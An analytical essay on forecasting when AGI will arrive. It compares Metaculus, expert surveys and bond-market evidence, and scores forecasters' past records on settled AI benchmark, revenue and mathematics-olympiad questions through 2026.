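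Comparing forecasts made at closer dates can also widen the gap between them. In February 2026 the Metaculus median was 2033, about 24 years earlier than the panel's overall median from that spring. The two forecasts were made within a few months of each other, so timing explains almost none of the gap. The wording may explain some of it, since the panel's question mentioned the year 2100, which could have pulled answers later. Much of the rest is probably real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, which averaging the two medians would hide. Readers still have to choose which group to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts underestimated recent progress and superforecasters underestimated it even more.

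### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Bond investors never have to say when they expect AGI, but their prices might reveal it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a forum post and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way lenders become scarce, and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise. In a simple version of the standard model:

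*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

Here *r* is the real rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction.

Take *ρ* as 1%, *γ* as 1 and ordinary growth as 2%. With no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. Now suppose that AGI could arrive in ten years and raise growth to 10% from then on:

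| What investors believe | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| AGI will not arrive | 3.0% |
| AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in ten years | 4.7% |
| AGI will certainly arrive in ten years | 8.3% |
| No AGI boom, but a 50% chance of extinction within 30 years | 5.3% |

A 50% chance of AGI raises a bond's yield by much less than half the amount that certainty would. The bond's price averages over the futures with and without AGI, and a safe payment is worth far more to people in the future where AGI has not made them rich. Yields are therefore fairly insensitive to AGI expectations until investors are close to certain.

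Still, 1.7 percentage points would be hard to miss, and real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their post. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the market was badly wrong. They later found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship.

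One objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can mean new kinds of goods as well as more of what people already buy. If AGI led to a treatment that added 50 healthy years to a life, people might save more now to afford it, and interest rates could fall.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, raises a more damaging objection. The simple model has one representative person, who gets richer when the economy does. In Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), households differ and AI can automate most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains can go to shareholders, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less and want protection. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), rates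 rose well before any breakthrough. If changing the assumptions about households can reverse the result, a low interest rate is poor evidence that AGI is far off.

### What bond yields did when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looks at changes in bond yields instead of their level. It measures how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors thought AI would transform the economy, a new model should have changed the price of bonds that have nothing to do with AI companies.

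Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. Andrews and Farboodi compared these declines with yield changes around randomly chosen dates in the same year and found that many were too large to be likely by chance. They also divided the releases by whether the Metaculus date for general AI had moved earlier or later around each one, and found that the declines came mostly around releases where it had moved earlier.

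The direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts for good news about AI. In the standard model with *γ* set to 2, it would mean that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It is hard to see why a better AI model would do either.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss explanations that avoid this conclusion, including Maresca's. Another is that the gains from AI go to wealthy people who save a lot, which increases demand for safe assets. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, are among those who point to the government's finances. Faster growth would bring in more tax, making government debt safer and lowering its yields. However, Björkegren finds in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around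 releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

The size of the effect is also open to doubt. Thirty permanent declines of 0.1 percentage points would add up to three points, yet 30-year Treasury yields were higher at the end of 2025 than when ChatGPT came out. Some of the measured periods overlap, which reduces the total, but either other news pushed yields up a great deal or the declines did not last much beyond the six weeks. Yields also began to fall before the releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest this is because outside testers already had some of the models, but yields could also have fallen early if something else were moving the market. They did check that the result did not depend on just two or three releases, and they controlled for economic surprises and market volatility.

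The result is decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it doesn't give a date for AGI. No other reading of the bond market will give one either until economists agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower yields.

### How independent the sources are

Sarma and colleagues treat the shared move towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it came from independent methods. The strength of that signal depends on how correlated the methods' errors are. Averaging *n* equally good estimates whose errors have a correlation of *c* is as good as averaging *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent ones. Three methods therefore count as 1.5 independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and as about 1.2 if it is 0.8.

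Nobody has measured the correlation, but there are signs that it is high. Researchers brought their HLMI date forward by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, and most of the Metaculus crowd's shift came in the year to spring 2023. Both groups had just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. Before that, their dates had not moved together. The crowd's date for general AI came forward by more than a decade between 2020 and 2022, while the researchers' HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022 and their FAOL date moved 28 years further away.

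If GPT-4 was good evidence that AGI was closer, every sensible forecaster should have predicted an earlier date. But their agreement then means that several groups read one piece of evidence the same way, so it would be wrong to count that evidence once for each group.

The groups also use each other's work. Some members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel cite METR's time horizons in their written reasons, and so do Kokotajlo and Lifland. Andrews and Farboodi relied on Metaculus to decide which model releases were good news, so their result isn't an independent check on the Metaculus date. The AI Impacts respondents are probably the most independent group because so few of them had thought much about timelines, but that also makes their dates the least considered.

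Even the agreement on direction does little to narrow down the date. Grace and colleagues list formal models whose median dates for human-level or transformative AI run from 2052, for one based on the computing power of the brain, to after 3000, for one that counts the insights still needed. Analysts have since fed newer data into the brain-based model and got dates around 2030. The methods that Sarma and colleagues compare have all moved to earlier dates, but their initial dates were decades apart, and the crowd and the expert panel were still decades apart in 2026.

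## How these forecasters have done on AI questions already settled

The Metaculus crowd and the expert panel are decades apart, so it would help to know which has been right before. Nobody can check their AGI forecasts yet, because no question about AGI's date has settled in a way that everyone accepts. The AI questions that have settled are mostly about test scores, company revenues and a mathematics competition, and few of the forecasts were made more than three years before the answer was known. These results are good evidence of how well people predict measurable AI progress, but much weaker evidence of how well they predict AGI.

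### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. On four questions about AI passing tests, both groups had expected slower progress. The table shows the chances they gave to the results that AI later achieved.

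| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results are not independent, because most of them stem from improvements in language models. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

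Both groups expected too much of green technology, and the experts were further off. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts may expect more of the technology they study than outsiders do, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

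Individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions suited such rules because they were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of all the forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, which favours crowd forecasts like those on Metaculus, but it did not beat the rule that continued the trend.

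The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views about long-run catastrophes. Although this result concerns risk rather than dates, it is a reason not to choose an AGI forecast by the forecaster's record of predicting AI test scores. A more relevant question, which settles in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

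### The olympiad market from start to finish

In February 2022 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, published their estimates of the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it at 8% at most, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. A Manifold market based on their disagreement, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, would resolve to yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

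Google's systems reached silver standard in July 2024, and one trader posted the news with the words "It's over". Others were less sure, and someone cited a study in which Apple researchers concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Then OpenAI's reasoning models arrived, and by about February 2025 the price was 82%. One trader spent 5,000 mana to raise it by one point, so this market was much harder to move than the yearly AGI markets.

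Some of the remaining doubt was about the rules. Traders argued over whether OpenAI's o3-mini could settle the market by solving the 2024 problems, which were already public. Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad, because the AI had to exist before the contest.

In July 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. It missed the sixth problem, in line with Christiano's separate forecast of a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem. Manifold settled the market on 9 December, almost five months after the contest.

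| Date | Forecaster | Chance of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Christiano | Under 8% | Over 0.85 |
| February 2022 | Yudkowsky | Over 16% | Under 0.71 |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| About February 2025 | Manifold traders | 82% | 0.03 |

In 2022, all of these forecasters thought a gold medal by 2025 was unlikely. By early 2025 the market considered it likely, and the price rose only 18 points when AI won the medal. Most of the change in opinion came before the event, but only after AI had nearly reached gold-medal standard.

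The one-in-*x* limit shows how surprising that change was. A rational forecaster who starts at 16% has at most about a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 82%, and the limit falls to one in 36 for one who starts at 2.3%. The superforecasters had probably been too confident that progress would be slow, since their forecasts were also too low on the other three AI tests, though they could have been unlucky.

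### A survey that got the benchmarks right

Forecasters who already expected fast progress did much better over a shorter period. At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, invited people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. It recruited mostly through X and its newsletter, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far from typical of AI researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results:

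| Question | Value when forecasters answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 55%, then 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
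| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. Forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3's score were too low, and those made afterwards were somewhat too high, so the errors partly cancelled out.

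People taking the survey could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges did, very close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. For revenue and public concern, only 65% did. The benchmark result is good, but it rests on only five outcomes, so having hundreds of ranges adds little evidence.

The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold, but it grew nearly fivefold. The survey's starting figure was out of date, though even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would have given only about $19 billion.

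Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters.

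Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 on the leaderboard. Two of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, came 10th and 16th, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where progress was slower than they had expected.

The 2026 edition of the survey closed in January and covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up its users' work. Nobody can score it until the year ends, but there is early evidence on one question, how quickly METR's time horizons double. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* copies that question, and its prices in March implied a median of about 3.9 months, close to METR's November estimate of 3.6 months.

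Forecasters who relied on the longer trend did worse. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes its author's prediction at the start of the year that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by December. Within weeks, the author thought this was too low. METR has since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, though on its new set of tasks.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

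Benjamin Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own forecasts with those of other members. In October 2026 he judged that the public and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most, followed by the experts, while the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
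| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most panelists lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above the average panelist | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most panelists 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
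| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, about 2054 | September 2026 |

Of the panel's questions in the table, only the one about work tasks has passed its date. The others settled early because AI had already beaten the forecast. This biases any scoring done in October, because a forecast for December that is too low can be proved wrong early, but one that is too high can't. Todd's forecast that the leading companies would reach $225 billion in revenue may turn out to be too high. The bias can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it makes the record look more one-sided than it may be by January.

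Todd attributes his inaccurate forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also thought in percentage points rather than ratios. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling reaches 32% after three more steps, while one that gains two points each time reaches only 10%. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

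The mathematics forecast comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose results have since been published. The median researcher thought AI would need about 30 years to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward, but it took 21 months. With a constant hazard rate, the median forecast implies about a 4% chance of a solution that early. Todd did hardly better, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

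Todd's verdict on company leaders seems to conflict with AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true. The other four were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the ledger counts a prediction as wrong if it misses its deadline, while Todd considers how late the event was. As a rule of thumb, he says that things the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. By that standard, a forecaster who misses most deadlines can still have a better idea of the pace than someone who expected the same things in 2040.

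*AI 2027* was also too fast on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and estimated in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65% of its pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. The scenario had AI going from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of its pace, that would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to late 2028. Before allowing for any help from AI itself, they expected progress to be slower than these projections because computing power and staff could not keep growing as fast. They had been too cautious about revenue, however. They had forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

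### Metaculus on AI and on other subjects

In May 2023 Metaculus reviewed its settled AI questions after a critic called its forecasts on them little better than chance. The community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, which also averaged over the whole life of each question, gives a score of 0.126 across all subjects.

The crowd beat the 0.25 baseline by 17% on AI questions and by 50% on all questions. The AI questions may have been harder, so this gap doesn't prove that the crowd was worse at forecasting AI. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.207 on events with a 29% chance and 0.126 on events with a 15% chance. Metaculus ran a simulation in which the crowd was perfectly calibrated on these 64 AI questions, and the simulated crowd scored worse than the real crowd's 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

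The crowd did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these forecasts with a measure that works like a Brier score averaged over every possible threshold. The crowd got 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that treated all values as equally likely. This is somewhat more encouraging for the AGI questions, which have the same format, but most of the 88 were about topics such as funding, publications and hardware.

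*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covered 111 questions about AI funded by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, of which 69 had settled by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Overall, their forecasts showed no bias in either direction. An earlier study, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found that forecasters had been overconfident and had also erred in both directions.

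Prieto doubts that all of these measures are very informative about AI. One was the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also settled before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. His results therefore show that forecasters can underestimate progress on benchmarks while overestimating it on other measures, but not whether this still holds in 2026.

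### Accuracy at long range

Prieto found that forecasts were not clearly less accurate on questions that took about two years to settle than on those that settled within a year. The median date for general AI on Metaculus is four years away, and the expert panel's is more than 20, so both are well beyond the range he could test.

Most other evidence also covers short periods. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters were as good at predicting events 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60. That eight-month advantage is impressive, but it is little evidence of how well they can forecast 2047. Tests of AI forecasters haven't supplied the long-range evidence either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters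 on ForecastBench* reports that several systems have caught up with the best people, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the questions settled so far are mostly short-range ones with plenty of data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but it is right that long-range questions are missing.

For prediction markets, a study of about one million settled questions on four platforms, over periods from hours to years, found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026)). An average over so many questions can hide poor calibration on the longest ones. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013), by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, found that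 prices were well calibrated shortly before settlement, but that far from settlement, contracts on unlikely events were priced too high and those on likely events too low. The cost of tying up money would produce the same pattern.

Almost nobody has scored forecasts over decades. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified the superforecasters, did so with three co-authors in 2023, using predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, even at short range. Accuracy also fell faster on borders. Long-range skill therefore seems possible on some subjects, but the study covered things that change slowly and rarely. AI changes quickly, and there has never been an AGI, so forecasters have no past cases to show how often such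 events occur.

The history of AGI predictions is discouraging. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predicted dates for human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). The most common prediction, regardless of who made it or when, was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to those that had already failed.

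A forecast that stays 20 years away can be rational, as the constant-hazard example showed. But if experts and amateurs give the same dates, the dates probably contain little expert knowledge. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put HLMI 24 years away, which is within the traditional range, but the Metaculus crowd's forecast of four years is not. The crowd also has more evidence than Simon had, because it can watch AI systems getting closer to the conditions it is forecasting.

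### Whether slow benchmark forecasts mean earlier AGI

If forecasters keep underestimating AI, their AGI dates may be too late. How much too late depends on how much of the progress needed for AGI the benchmarks measure. The researchers' median forecast for HLMI was 2047, which was 24 years away at the time. If benchmark scores have since risen twice as fast as they assumed, and HLMI requires only the abilities that benchmarks measure, the wait would halve and the median would move to 2035. If those abilities account for only a third of the wait, and the rest depends on things that have progressed as expected, such as robots, the wait would shrink by four years and the median would move to 2043.

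People who make identical benchmark forecasts can disagree about that share. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. The 2025 survey supports the distinction. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. The results therefore lend as much credibility to respondents with later dates as to those with earlier ones, although the AI Futures Project noted that good benchmark forecasts from a group with a median of 2030 would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030.

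Forecasts have also been wrong in the other direction, predicting AGI too early. Every date extrapolated from Thompson's countdown that has now passed was too early. On the official record, so was the Metaculus crowd's January 2026 median for weakly general AI. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

It has become harder to defend the view that AI is better at tests than at useful work, though. Revenue, which reflects what customers find useful, has exceeded the forecasts of superforecasters, the 2025 survey's enthusiasts and even *AI 2027*. In 2026, AI also solved open mathematical problems, whose answers were not already known. Todd had expected a larger gap between AI's performance on test problems and on open ones, but there turned out to be little. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so the gap may be wider in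 management or medicine, but forecasters can no longer assume that it will be wide everywhere.

The case for an earlier date is therefore strongest for old forecasts of mental work. It is weaker for recent forecasts, because the people who made them had already seen the surprises of 2025 and 2026, so adjusting by the full size of the past error would count those surprises twice. It is also weak for the Metaculus date for general AI, which probably depends on a robot that can build a model car. The expert panel's median of 2050 looks most in need of an earlier date, because it concerns mental work and the panel's forecasts of time horizons were already proving too slow before its survey closed.
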